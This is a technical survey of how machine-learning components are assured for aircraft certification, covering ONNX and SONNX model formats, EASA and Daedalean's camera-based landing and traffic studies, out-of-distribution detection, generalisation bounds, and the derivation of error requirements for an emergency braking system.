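ONNX is convenient because nearly every training program can export to it. Its specification leaves the method of execution open by design, so the same file can run on an interpreter, as generated code or directly in hardware. That freedom is a shortcoming for aircraft use. The 2025 study by Valot and colleagues found that some operator definitions lack critical details and that the format does not specify what happens when a result is out of range, so ONNX does not meet even SL1. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) adds that ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematically exact definition of what a file computes, and that the standard keeps changing.

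Translation mistakes are probably a greater danger than rounding. *TorchLean* (2026) cites studies of deep-learning bugs in which many failures came from such mistakes, including arrays of the wrong shape, different padding at the edges of an image and unintended changes of number format. These mistakes can produce large errors, and comparing outputs will usually catch them if the inputs exercise the faulty part.

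SONNX, or Safe ONNX, is an attempt to close the gap by defining a restricted version of ONNX for critical systems. For each operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, its working group writes an explanation in words, a mathematical definition and examples. ANITI's *Proposition stage IRT* (2025) names the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry and Airbus as joint leaders of the group, and Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Thales, ONERA and CEA among its members.

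*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a SONNX offshoot, goes further for a subset of operations. Its developers write an abstract specification of the mathematics and a concrete version close to a C program. They prove that the concrete version satisfies the abstract one, then automatically extract C code from it. The work is at an early stage, and the first export module submitted for Aidge, an open-source toolchain for embedded AI, handled only addition.

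Valot and colleagues call the approach promising but did not use it. They object that it introduces a format with little support in the machine-learning community, and that fixing each algorithm prevents engineers from optimising for particular hardware. Valot also co-authored a paper on SONNX, and so knows the project well.

The first objection depends on how SONNX develops. In the conference talk *SONNX*, Jenn presents the aim as meeting industrial safety needs without diverging from the ONNX standard, and a restricted profile could in principle remain readable by ordinary ONNX tools. To allow optimisation, Critical Software proposes that engineers test faster versions against the verified code as a reference. The faster code could then perform operations in a different order, but its results would often match only approximately. The applicant would again have to justify a margin, because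 SONNX can make the correct answer clear but doesn't settle how far an implementation may depart from it.

Graphics processors make this harder. They split a long sum among many small processing units and combine the partial results, so the order of addition depends on how the program divides the work. In some programs, the order can vary from one run to the next. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) proposes recording the division of work in the model description, using an extension of another exchange format, NNEF, and demonstrates this on an Nvidia Xavier platform. The weight estimator avoids the problem because it is small enough to run on conventional aircraft processors, but large image networks are often too big for them.

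### How much existing software assurance already covers

Most of the work after training is familiar to aviation software engineers. Valot and colleagues treat the learned component's requirements as DO-178C high-level requirements, and say that from there "the implementation is rather classical".

| Task | Coverage by existing software assurance |
|---|---|
| Generating code, checking memory and timing | Full for conventional processors |
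| Rescaling inputs and outputs | Full, through tests inside, at and beyond the range limits |
| Storing the weights and detecting corruption | Full, under existing rules for separate data files |
| Showing that trained and inference models match | Partial: the comparison is an ordinary test, but somebody has to choose the reference, the inputs and any permitted difference |
| Showing that the estimates are accurate | Very little: the evidence is statistical and depends on the data |

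Exact reproduction keeps the fourth task small, which is a good reason to prefer it for a model of this size. An approximate match requires software engineers to understand how small changes affect each performance measure, and the R² formula shows that specialists can get this wrong.

Experience in the United States also suggests that the older framework can accommodate a simple network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on how to approve a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm and is at level D because it only advises the pilot. The weight estimator is a harder case because it has no algorithm to imitate and would be one level higher.

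The applicant also has to reassess the match after any change to the aircraft computer or, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, to its development tools. A new compiler version that turned on fused instructions by default would break exact reproduction, even if the model and its weights had not changed.

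## Landing guidance from a camera: performance on images never seen

The helicopter weight estimator takes 350 numbers, each with a physical meaning and a known range. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, each of which means little on its own. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean developed the detailed concept of learning assurance in two joint studies of systems that process such images, between July 2019 and May 2021. The first, CoDANN (Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks), covered landing guidance, and the second, CoDANN II, covered detecting other aircraft.

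### The two camera systems

EASA uses the landing system as a worked example in its 2024 guidance. The system helps pilots of small aircraft land on hard runways in daylight and good visibility, with a camera on the nose as its only external sensor. It works in five steps:

1. Ordinary software prepares the camera image.
2. A neural network finds the runway, and ordinary software cuts out that part of the image.
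3. A neural network locates the runway's four corners in the cut-out.
4. Ordinary software calculates the aircraft's position from the corners and smooths the result over successive images.
5. A cockpit display shows how far the aircraft is from the planned glide path, much as a radio landing system does.

The designers deliberately kept the learned part small. The network processes one image at a time, so engineers can use established methods to analyse everything that depends on time, such as the aircraft's motion.

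Smoothing reduces only some kinds of error, though. Averaging ten images reduces a 2-pixel scatter in the network's corner positions to about 0.6 pixels if the errors in successive images are independent. But if the network misjudges a particular runway by the same 2 pixels in every image, averaging does not reduce the error. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, expect such persistent errors where training data are sparse or the task is harder than usual. The usual smoothing methods assume that these errors do not occur, so developers have to look for them separately.

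The traffic system in the second study finds aeroplanes, helicopters and drones, including those that do not broadcast their position. Ordinary software splits each 12-megapixel picture into at least 54 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. For each tile, the network outputs boxes around possible aircraft, each with a category and a confidence value. A tracking program then links boxes from successive pictures and reports an aircraft only after confirming the track. Without tracking, a network that drew a false box in one of every 10,000 tiles would raise a false alarm about every 185 pictures.

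Cima and colleagues rated the consequences of failure for two uses of the traffic system. When the system advises a pilot, a failure that it announces is minor, but a silent failure with another aircraft on a collision course is hazardous. If the aircraft flies itself instead, the same silent failure is catastrophic. The ratings for the advisory version assume that pilots watch for other aircraft as carefully as they did before they had the system, which is optimistic if the system is usually right.

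### What the studies demonstrated

The studies showed that a developer can follow the W-shaped process for a realistic product. In the landing example, people marked the four runway corners in every image, and others checked samples of their work. One group created the test set and another created the development data, and the developers had no access to the test set. The data was also divided by runway and landing, so that the test set included some runways the network had not trained on.

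The studies did not demonstrate that either system was safe enough to approve. According to EASA, the landing project never captured the complete system and component requirements that a real assessment would depend on. For confidentiality reasons, the public version of CoDANN II omits the fault trees, the assurance levels and the analysis of how the network and the tracker work together. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the network's error rates lead to an acceptable rate for the whole system. When EASA announced the first report, it called the work a "first major step" and noted that the work relied on certain assumptions and a single use case.

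The FAA then tried the W-shaped process itself. Future Transport News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance* explains that the aim was to find out whether the process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's certification rules. The FAA's 2022 report on the project compared the system's outputs in flight with satellite positioning and, where available, a radio landing system. This shows how the system performed on those flights, but a flight campaign contains far too few landings to measure rare failures.

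### The first certification project

The traffic system went further towards approval than the landing system. Daedalean developed it into a product called PilotEye with the US avionics maker Avidyne. According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for approval to install PilotEye on existing aircraft, with EASA reviewing the application at the same time. In May 2023, Avidyne was reportedly aiming for approval that year (Hughes, 2023, *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first*).

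Two years later, AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (June 2025) reported that the two authorities had completed two of four audits of PilotEye and a helicopter version, both at level C, and that Daedalean expected approval by the end of the year. In October 2025, AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, still described PilotEye as undergoing certification, almost four years after the application.

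The hazardous rating in CoDANN II would normally lead to level B, which is above EASA's initial limit. The safety claim for the product is presumably narrower than the one for the system in the study. For example, it may not include credit for detecting traffic that the pilot fails to see.

Daedalean's priorities have also changed since the drone developer Destinus agreed to buy it in August 2025. Destinus planned to concentrate on advanced uncrewed aircraft, according to AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025). It completed the purchase in January 2026 for 180 million Swiss francs and said it would continue Daedalean's civil work while speeding up military uses (Destinus, 2026). The first product to test learning assurance in a full approval has taken much longer than its makers predicted, though published sources do not show how much of the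 delay the learned component caused.

### Why nobody can list every background

The landing system's operational design domain (ODD) includes altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and the image's brightness and contrast. Engineers can measure all of these and check how well the data cover them. But two images can match on all eight and still show very different scenes. One runway may lie among ploughed fields and another beside a straight canal that looks a lot like a runway.

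EASA's example defines the possible inputs as the images that a particular camera can capture over a given region, under the stated conditions. This definition includes every background without listing any. A team can therefore use it to check whether a given image belongs to the ODD, but not to find out which kinds of image are missing from its data.

Cima and colleagues give an example of the errors that result. During development, Daedalean's traffic network identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The training pictures included a type of helicopter whose rotor rests on a roughly cone-shaped part. The ODD of a system for detecting aircraft in flight would not have listed traffic cones.

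In a well-known story, probably folklore, a network learned to detect tanks from the time of day, because people had photographed the tanks at one hour and the empty fields at another. Time of day is an obvious ODD parameter, so a table of time against the presence of a tank would have exposed the fault before training, whereas the cone was noticed only when the network made the mistake.

Engineers can add measurements of the image itself to the ODD, such as contrast or the amount of fine texture. It helps to calculate these for separate parts of the image, since glare may hide an aircraft in one corner while the average brightness looks normal. However, correcting an image can conceal a problem. If software brightens a very dark image, the result passes the brightness check but still contains less detail than one taken in good light.

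### Detecting unfamiliar images

The first CoDANN study proposed a "distribution discriminator" to deal with features that nobody has listed. This program tests whether an image, or a set of images, fits the distribution the developers intended. During development, it can help check whether the data are representative. In flight, it can warn that the current image is out of distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the developers based their performance claims.

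Statistical tests work poorly on data with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so most discriminators first reduce each image to a much shorter list of numbers. One way to do this is with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. If the autoencoder was trained on ordinary approach images, a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unusual.

If the short descriptions of a data set have the wrong distribution, the images do too, so a discriminator can show that the data are unsuitable. Passing its test does not show that they are suitable, because the images may still differ in something that the compression discarded.

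The network's own confidence is simpler to use but often too high. A well-calibrated network is wrong on about 30 per cent of the images for which it reports 70 per cent confidence, but Cima and colleagues cite research showing that modern networks are often poorly calibrated. Developers can correct the confidence values using validation data, but the correction applies only to images like those in the validation data, so it may fail on the images that matter here.

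EASA's landing example names ODIN, a 2018 method for detecting unfamiliar images that works with networks that sort images into categories. ODIN divides the network's category scores by a large constant before turning them into probabilities. It also changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the highest probability. This change tends to raise the probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, so a threshold on the result can separate them. The corner-finding network outputs positions instead of categories, so it would need an adapted version of ODIN.

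In one test in the ODIN paper, with the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, ODIN wrongly accepted 4.3 per cent of unfamiliar ones, compared with 34.7 per cent for a method that used the network's ordinary confidence. But the unfamiliar images were fairly easy to recognise as unfamiliar, because they came from a different collection of small photographs.

The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark of 2023, a harder comparison, separated unfamiliar images that differ greatly from the training data from those that resemble it. Its main measure is how often a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. With networks trained on a large photograph collection, ODIN scored roughly 89 per cent on the very different images and 75 per cent on the similar ones. The unfamiliar images from a landing camera will mostly be of the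 similar kind, since an unfamiliar approach still shows ground, sky and a runway.

Cima and colleagues call for a careful estimate of how often the detector would miss unfamiliar data, but publish no measured rates for their own system. They argue that, for landing and traffic detection, the detector needs a high assurance level along with the network and the tracker, because the performance claims hold only for familiar images. Researchers on an earlier automatic taxiing project relied less on their detector. They used an autoencoder as one of several checks on a network that followed the runway centreline, and did not count it as a trusted component. They could do this because the system also checked the aircraft's position by satellite and could stop the aircraft. The stricter requirement seems right for an aircraft in the air, which cannot stop when its camera shows something new.

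### What a generalisation bound says

Suppose the detector worked perfectly and every image in service came from the intended distribution. The developer would still have to show that good results on the development data carry over to new images. EASA asks for a numerical bound on the generalisation gap, which its guidance defines as

G = |E_out − E_in|,

where E_in is the model's error on the training data and E_out is its expected error in operation. A bound has the form

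P(G < ε) > 1 − δ.

If a team repeatedly collected a new data set of the same size and trained a model on each, the gap would reach ε or more in less than a fraction δ of those repetitions. The guarantee therefore applies to the procedure of collecting data and training a model, and it allows for a small chance that this particular data set was misleading.

The derivation starts with a single model that somebody fixed before collecting the data. Count each image as right or wrong, for instance according to whether every corner is within two pixels. The share of errors among n independent images then behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far that share can stray from the true rate:

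P(gap ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Training breaks the condition that the model was fixed beforehand, because the algorithm uses the data to choose among many possible models. One of them may fit the training images well by luck. If there were M candidates, the chance that at least one had a misleading score would be at most M times as large. The resulting bound on the gap is

ε = √[ln(2M/δ) / 2n].

A neural network has practically unlimited settings for its weights, so M is too large to be useful. In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced it with the number of different patterns of answers the model family can produce on a finite set of images. This number depends on the family's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can divide three suitably placed points into two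 groups in all eight ways, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen.

For n training images, EASA gives the resulting bound as

G < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

More data makes the bound smaller and a more flexible model makes it larger. For networks built from ReLU nodes, d grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of layers, so a network with a million weights and ten layers may have a VC dimension of around 10 million. With 100 million training images, 2n/d is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3.0. The bound is then

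√(10,000,000 × 3.0 / 100,000,000) ≈ 0.55.

The term with δ hardly matters, since even for 99.9 per cent confidence it adds only 7 to a sum of 30 million. A common textbook version of the formula adds 1 to the logarithm, which raises the result to 0.63.

A gap of 0.55 means that a model with a 1 per cent error rate in training is guaranteed an error rate below 56 per cent in service, a weaker guarantee than the 50 per cent error rate expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. With 10 billion images the bound falls to about 0.09. Reaching 0.01 would take about 1.2 trillion images, which a camera recording 30 images a second would need some 1,300 years to collect.

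The bound has to hold for the worst model in the family and for any distribution of images, including ones very unlike views of runways, so these results do not mean that the network is bad. Real networks usually generalise much better than the bound guarantees, but the formula cannot show that a particular one does. Figures like these are why EASA considers the classical bounds too loose for most large networks.

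### What newer bounds improve

EASA cites research from 2018 that uses compression to get a smaller bound, relying on the fact that training finds a fairly simple model within a very flexible family. If a trained network still works after engineers compress it to b bits, using a scheme they chose in advance, the compressed network is one of at most 2ᵇ candidates, and the formula for M candidates applies with M = 2ᵇ. For a network that compresses to a million bits, the bound on the gap with 100 million images is about 0.06 instead of 0.55. Reaching 0.01 would still take about 3.5 billion images, and the guarantee covers the compressed network, which may be less accurate than the original.

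Another approach gives guarantees for a network whose weights vary slightly at random. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used it on a simple task with handwritten digits and about 55,000 training images. They guaranteed an error rate of no more than about 16 per cent, while the measured rate was about 3 per cent. This was an advance on classical bounds, which give no useful guarantee for such a network. But an aircraft component normally has fixed weights, and a guarantee of 16 per cent is of little use to a developer who must show 1 per cent or less.

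EASA leaves open the possibility of applicants using sharper bounds in future. For the landing system, Daedalean combined theoretical arguments about the model's complexity with direct evaluation on test data.

### Measuring the error on a separate test set

A developer can avoid most of the difficulty by using images that had no part in training. The model is then fixed before anyone collects its results on the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without any allowance for other candidates. Solving it for the number of images gives

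n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A gap of 0.01 at 99.9 per cent confidence requires about 38,000 images (7.6 divided by 0.0002), whatever the size of the network. If the model is wrong on 2 per cent of them, its true error rate is, with the same confidence, between 1 and 3 per cent.

The same reasoning shows how many more images a team needs to compare several models on one test set. If the team finalizes twenty models before seeing any results, setting M to 20 raises the requirement to about 53,000 images, and the guarantee then covers whichever model the team selects. The increase is modest, but the guarantee does not cover a model that the team changes after seeing its test results.

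The 38,000 images also have to be independent, but images from the same approach are not. Suppose they come from 380 approaches with 100 images each, and the model gets either all the images in an approach right or all of them wrong. The test then contains only 380 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.01 to 0.10. The true figure will usually be in between, depending on how strongly errors persist from one image to the next. It is safer to count runways or approaches than images.

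### Showing that failures are rare

A gap of 0.01 is far too coarse for a serious failure. If the developer needs to show a failure probability below one in 100,000, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 18 billion samples at 95 per cent confidence. A test with no failures allows a more direct calculation. If each sample fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p with 95 per cent confidence, this chance has to be at most 0.05. For small p, that gives

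n ≈ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p.

The table applies this to whole landings, for a fleet that makes 10,000 of them a day.

| Failure probability to rule out, per landing | Landings needed with no failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | About 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 820 years |

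With one failure in the test, the developer needs about 474,000 landings instead of 300,000 to support a failure probability below one in 100,000. If the developer changes the model in response, the count starts again from zero.

The network alone would not pass such a test. If it is wrong on 1 per cent of images, it will make about 3,000 errors in 300,000 independent images. The low failure rate has to come from the whole system, including the smoothing, the monitors and the pilot. Converting errors per image into a risk per flight hour requires assumptions about all of them. The fault trees missing from CoDANN II would show how much of the required reliability Daedalean assigned to each part.

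Simulators can produce billions of images at little cost, but the developer would still need real images to show that the model makes the same errors on real landings as on simulated ones.

### The assumption that all these numbers share

Every calculation above assumes that the developer samples the data independently and from the same distribution as the inputs in operation. Cima and colleagues treat this assumption as crucial for both the development data and the inputs in flight. More data from the same source does not make it more likely to hold. Three billion landings at large European airports in summer would provide little evidence of how the system performs on a snow-covered runway in northern Canada.

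Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only average performance, so the model can still fail often at a few airports. A developer can set a separate bound for each group of conditions, but twenty groups require about 38,000 images each, or 760,000 in all, and the bounds cover only groups that someone has thought to define.

When the assumption fails, the detector has to catch the scenes the model can't handle. Suppose one landing in 1,000 shows a kind of scene absent from all the data, and the model always fails on it. The model then fails on at least one landing in 1,000, however many ordinary landings it has passed. If a detector catches 95 per cent of these scenes, one landing in 20,000 still goes wrong. To reduce that to one in 100,000, the detector has to catch 99 per cent, and the best-known methods fall well short of that when the unfamiliar images resemble the training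 data.

With a stricter threshold, the detector rejects more unfamiliar scenes but also more good images. Even a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar images rejects one in twenty. The landing system can compensate for an occasional lost image by smoothing, but it would be nearly useless if the detector often switched the guidance off on normal approaches.

The developer also has to show that the detector catches 99 per cent of unfamiliar scenes. By the 3/p rule, testing it on 300 such scenes without a miss would give 95 per cent confidence. That is a small test by the standards of this field, but the scenes would have to be a random sample of the unfamiliar scenes that aircraft will meet in service. Methods for measuring a data set's completeness can reduce the number of unfamiliar scenes, but they do not provide a way to sample those that remain, because the team can deliberately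 collect only scenes it has already thought of.

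## An aircraft emergency braking system: from model errors to accident risk

An aircraft emergency braking system warns the crew, and can apply the brakes, when a taxiing aircraft approaches an area it must not enter. Europe's ATM Master Plan, which sets out planned changes to air traffic management, includes automatic braking before a limit such as a lit stop bar. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center have studied a version that uses a camera and a neural network to find "no entry" signs. They have published most of the steps for deriving the network's acceptable error rate from the system's acceptable failure rate, steps that Daedalean's traffic study left out for confidentiality.

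### What the system does and how it can fail

Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) published the original analysis in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. Pai (2025) corrected and extended it in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. In the braking system, ordinary software prepares the camera images, and the network classifies each one by whether it contains the sign. Ordinary software then counts the detections over 12 images and confirms the sign if there are enough. A controller then alerts the crew or signals the brakes. There is no second channel, so a fault at any step can disable the function.

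The number of images follows from the aircraft's motion. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's assumed reaction time of three seconds. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. If the system has to detect signs from 85 metres, that leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. At ten images a second, the system receives 12 images in that time.

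The system can miss a sign, or it can warn or brake when there is no sign. A missed sign leaves the crew no worse off than without the system, provided they are still looking for signs themselves. Needless braking can hurt people directly. RecallCheck's *AIRBUS A320-232*, a copy of a US accident record, describes an airliner captain who braked hard by mistake while taxiing at Orlando in July 2024. The sudden stop seriously hurt one person. No automation was involved, but an automatic system that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, about 0.6 g, could also seriously hurt anyone standing in the cabin.

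The 2024 assessment rated both a lost alert and a faulty alert as minor, which allows one failure in 1,000 flight hours and normally leads to level D. The rating assumes that the pilot remains the main protection. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, an earlier study of a similar sign detector by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, placed a version that could brake automatically at level C and one for fully autonomous taxiing at level A or B. Pai analyses only the alert, so the figures below do not cover automatic braking, which is more dangerous.

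### From a safety target to a requirement on the network

In a fault tree, which sets out the combinations of failures that lead to a hazard, engineers normally include only hardware failures. Pai also includes the network's errors. A network with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same image, so it doesn't fail at random, but the images it receives vary unpredictably. Its failure probability is therefore the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong:

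P(failure) = Σ P(x), over every input x for which the answer is wrong.

Under this definition, the failure probability depends on the conditions of use as well as the network's weights. The same network could be much more likely to fail at a foggy airport than at a sunny one.

Under the fault tree, the learned component may fail to detect a sign at most 4 times in 10,000 flights. An average flight lasts four hours, so this is one failure per 10,000 flight hours, a tenth of the limit for the whole alert function. The aircraft passes an average of two "no entry" signs per flight, so the component may miss at most 2 in every 10,000 signs.

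To turn this into a limit for single images, Pai assumes that the camera works, that the data arrive intact and that nothing in view resembles a "no entry" sign. He considers only cases in which a sign is present. He also assumes that the network has the same probability p of missing the sign in each image, and that the misses are independent. If the software needs at least 6 detections in 12 images, the component fails when the network misses 7 or more:

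P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12.

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images the network misses, which is 792 for 7 misses. If p is 0.1, the term for 7 misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047, and the remaining terms bring the total to 0.00005. The component would then miss one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the rate the target allows. It would just meet the target at p = 0.124.

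| Part of the system | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Alert function | No more than 1 malfunction in 1,000 flight hours |
| Learned component | Misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 |
| Counting software | Confirms a sign after 6 detections in 12 images |
| Network in operation | Misses the sign in at most 12.4% of images |
| Network in testing | Misses the sign in at most 10% of images |
| Test data | At least 26,393 independent samples |

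The last figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Pai takes half the difference between 12.4 and 10 per cent as the permitted gap between test and operation, and allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the test is misleading.

These calculations are sensitive to small changes in the design. The 2024 assessment required only 5 detections and allowed the network to miss the sign in 19 per cent of images. Pai criticises the assessment for using an approximate formula. The exact formula gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000 for those values, twice the allowance. Requiring fewer detections also makes false alarms more likely. If the network wrongly detected a sign in 1 per cent of images, independently each time, a 5-of-12 rule would produce a false confirmation about 85 times as often as a 6-of-12 rule.

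A detector that is wrong on one image in ten would be good enough for an aircraft because the system combines 12 images.

### How combining images relaxes the target

The effect is larger for a stricter target. Suppose the system were allowed one failure in 100,000 hours, the usual limit for a major failure. At ten frames a second, it would process 3.6 billion frames in that time. If every wrong frame caused a failure, the network could get only about 3 frames in 10 billion wrong. Demonstrating that error rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 11 billion independent frames without an error.

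If a failure requires several wrong frames close together, the limit for each frame is much looser. The table assumes independent errors and counts every frame as a possible start of a failure, which slightly overstates the risk.

| What causes a system failure | Allowed error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Any wrong frame | 3 in 10 billion |
| 3 wrong frames in a row | 1 in 1,500 |
| 7 wrong frames out of 12 in a row | 1 in 60 |

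The 7-of-12 rule raises the network's allowable error rate by a factor of about 60 million, from 3 in 10 billion to 1 in 60. Good detectors can achieve 1 in 60 under favourable conditions, but 3 in 10 billion is far too low for anyone to verify by testing.

### How correlated errors undo the gain

Errors in successive frames are rarely independent. If snow covers half of a sign in one frame, it will still be there a tenth of a second later, and the network will probably make the same mistake again.

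Suppose a network is wrong on 1 per cent of frames, which is within the limit of 1 in 60. Nine-tenths of the errors are scattered at random, but the rest come in runs of 20 frames, or two seconds. Of the 36,000 frames the network processes each hour, 36 belong to such runs. That makes 1.8 runs an hour, and each one causes a failure under the 7-of-12 rule, so the system fails almost twice an hour instead of once in 100,000 hours.

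Pai acknowledges that images from a taxiing aircraft are not independent. He says that he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify them with realistic, correlated data. This approach is reasonable. He also argues that random errors lie between perfect performance and consistent failure, so requirements based on them are the "tolerable worst-case". That does not follow, because a network with clustered errors also lies between those extremes and can be much worse than one with random errors.

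Suppose one sign in a hundred is difficult to detect, perhaps because dirt covers it, and the network misses such signs in 90 per cent of their images. It misses the other signs in 9 per cent of theirs. Its average miss rate is 9.8 per cent, which meets the limit for testing. But the component almost always fails on the difficult signs, so it misses about one sign in a hundred, 50 times the allowance.

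Developers therefore also have to test the requirement for whole signs on complete sequences. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about 15,000 independent encounters with signs, with no misses. Testing single images instead might require nearly as many encounters to collect 26,393 independent images. The limit for single images is still useful during design, because engineers can use it to check early whether a network is close to good enough and to estimate how much a change to the counting rule would help.

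Clustering affects false alarms in the same way. A red panel that looks like a sign may stay in view for several seconds and produce a detection in every frame. Pai's assumptions exclude such objects, and he says that leaving them out makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be". He also leaves robustness to future work and notes that the miss rate may change if operating conditions drift.

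### What an average can hide

An overall miss rate can easily hide a dangerous set of conditions, as the group's data for the earlier sign detector show. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tagged their simulated images by airport, weather, time of day and viewing position. Of 552 images in one table, 48 show snow. A network that missed the signs in all 48 but found every other sign would have a miss rate of 8.7 per cent and pass a 10 per cent limit, even though it would be useless at a snowy airport.

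On any one flight, an aircraft doesn't meet conditions in the same proportions as in the data. During a snowstorm, nearly every sign it passes belongs to the worst group, so the network is most likely to fail. The pilot may also need the network most then, because the signs can be hard for the crew to see.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, looked for such groups in a runway detector for the autonomous-flight company Xwing. Their limit was one failure in 10,000 approaches. On validation images, the detector scored 0.99 out of 1 for the precision of its runway corners. They then used an algorithm that chooses each simulated test based on the results so far, focusing on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. After 33 tests, they estimated the failure probability at 58 in 10,000 and found that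 failures were concentrated at longer distances.

One option was to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, which in their example would meet the limit. This is a good solution because an aircraft can measure its distance from the runway independently. The estimate is rough because the team stopped the search early, as they meant only to illustrate the method. They also varied only distance and approach angle, so the search could not reveal a problem with, say, wet runways.

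### The case for existing standards at low criticality

Developers may not need a new form of assurance if a failure has only minor consequences. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) make this argument in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, having first presented it at a conference in 2021. They accept that nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements or meaningfully measure its structural coverage, but DO-178C does not require either at level D.

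Their argument depends on the standard's distinction between high-level requirements and the low-level ones from which programmers write code. They propose training the network during system design and then giving it to the software engineers as a set of low-level requirements, since a trained network is already a precise list of calculations. At level D, the developer does not have to trace or verify low-level requirements, but must still write high-level requirements in ordinary language, test the finished program against them, and control versions and quality. All of this is possible for a network. The group reaches the same conclusion for the hardware and system standards.

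The argument is a persuasive reading of the rules. The FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on a level D network that recommends cruising altitudes suggests that an authority can accept something similar. Waiting for a new standard could also keep useful pilot aids out of the cockpit.

However, the argument does not show that the little evidence level D requires is enough for a network. In conventional software, somebody has written each line on purpose, even if the authority does not check the tracing. DO-178C also has no objectives for collecting or labelling training data, so an applicant could comply with it and still use badly unrepresentative data. Tests against the high-level requirements then have to provide most of the assurance.

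The group's own example shows how weak those tests can be. For the level D version of the sign detector, Dmitriev and colleagues required the network to detect 95 per cent of signs. They say they chose the numbers in their system requirements arbitrarily, which is acceptable for a demonstration but leaves the link to safety unproven. They used about 500 simulated images and 50 real ones taken from online videos. After testing the network on the real images, they used them for further training, so a second test on them would not have been independent. The system only had to recognise signs within 75 metres. With the speeds and reaction time in the braking study, that would leave time for about 5 images instead of 12.

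Level C is harder because it adds objectives for tracing and structural coverage. In the 2023 study, Dmitriev and colleagues added a second network with a different design. Different people developed the two networks, using different programming languages and images from different flight simulators. A monitor blocks the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign or if the positions they give for it are too far apart. The team examined 23 additional objectives. They met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the model instead of the installed program, and justified the other 5, including those on tracing and structural coverage, by pointing to the two networks and the monitor.

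This design treats each network as level D and the whole as level C, which EASA's guidance does not allow inside a learned component. The networks may also fail together, since fog affects both however different their code is. Requiring them to agree protects against needless braking but causes the system to miss more signs. If each network independently misses 10 per cent of signs, then for 19 per cent of signs at least one network will miss, and the monitor blocks the output when they disagree. The monitor also marks that output as invalid, so the crew could at least know that the system is not working.

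For the most critical functions, researchers are looking beyond the existing objectives. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) uses overarching properties, the more general basis for certification that includes innocuity.

### Air Sight: scoring the evidence

In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried to make the level D approach quicker and easier to repeat. Their example, Air Sight, identifies military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. They keep DO-178C for the ordinary software and add checks for the network, its data and its users.

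Software checked the data for errors, unusual images and drift. It also measured the network's accuracy and tested the network with noise, blur and partly hidden vehicles. People still helped check how the parts worked together, how the system handled uncertain cases and whether operators could use it. The team converted the results into scores out of 100 and combined them into an "assurance profile".

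| Process | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 30% |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 35% |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 20% |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 15% |
| Overall | 74.7 | |

The team rates 74.7 as "moderate assurance" on its scale and concludes that Air Sight meets the criteria for level D. When the team added random noise to the validation images, the network still found 75 per cent of the vehicles, and 79 per cent of its detections were correct. The team considered the drop from normal performance minimal. Whether missing a quarter of the vehicles is acceptable depends on how the crew uses the information. Unlike Pai, the team does not derive a limit from a safety target.

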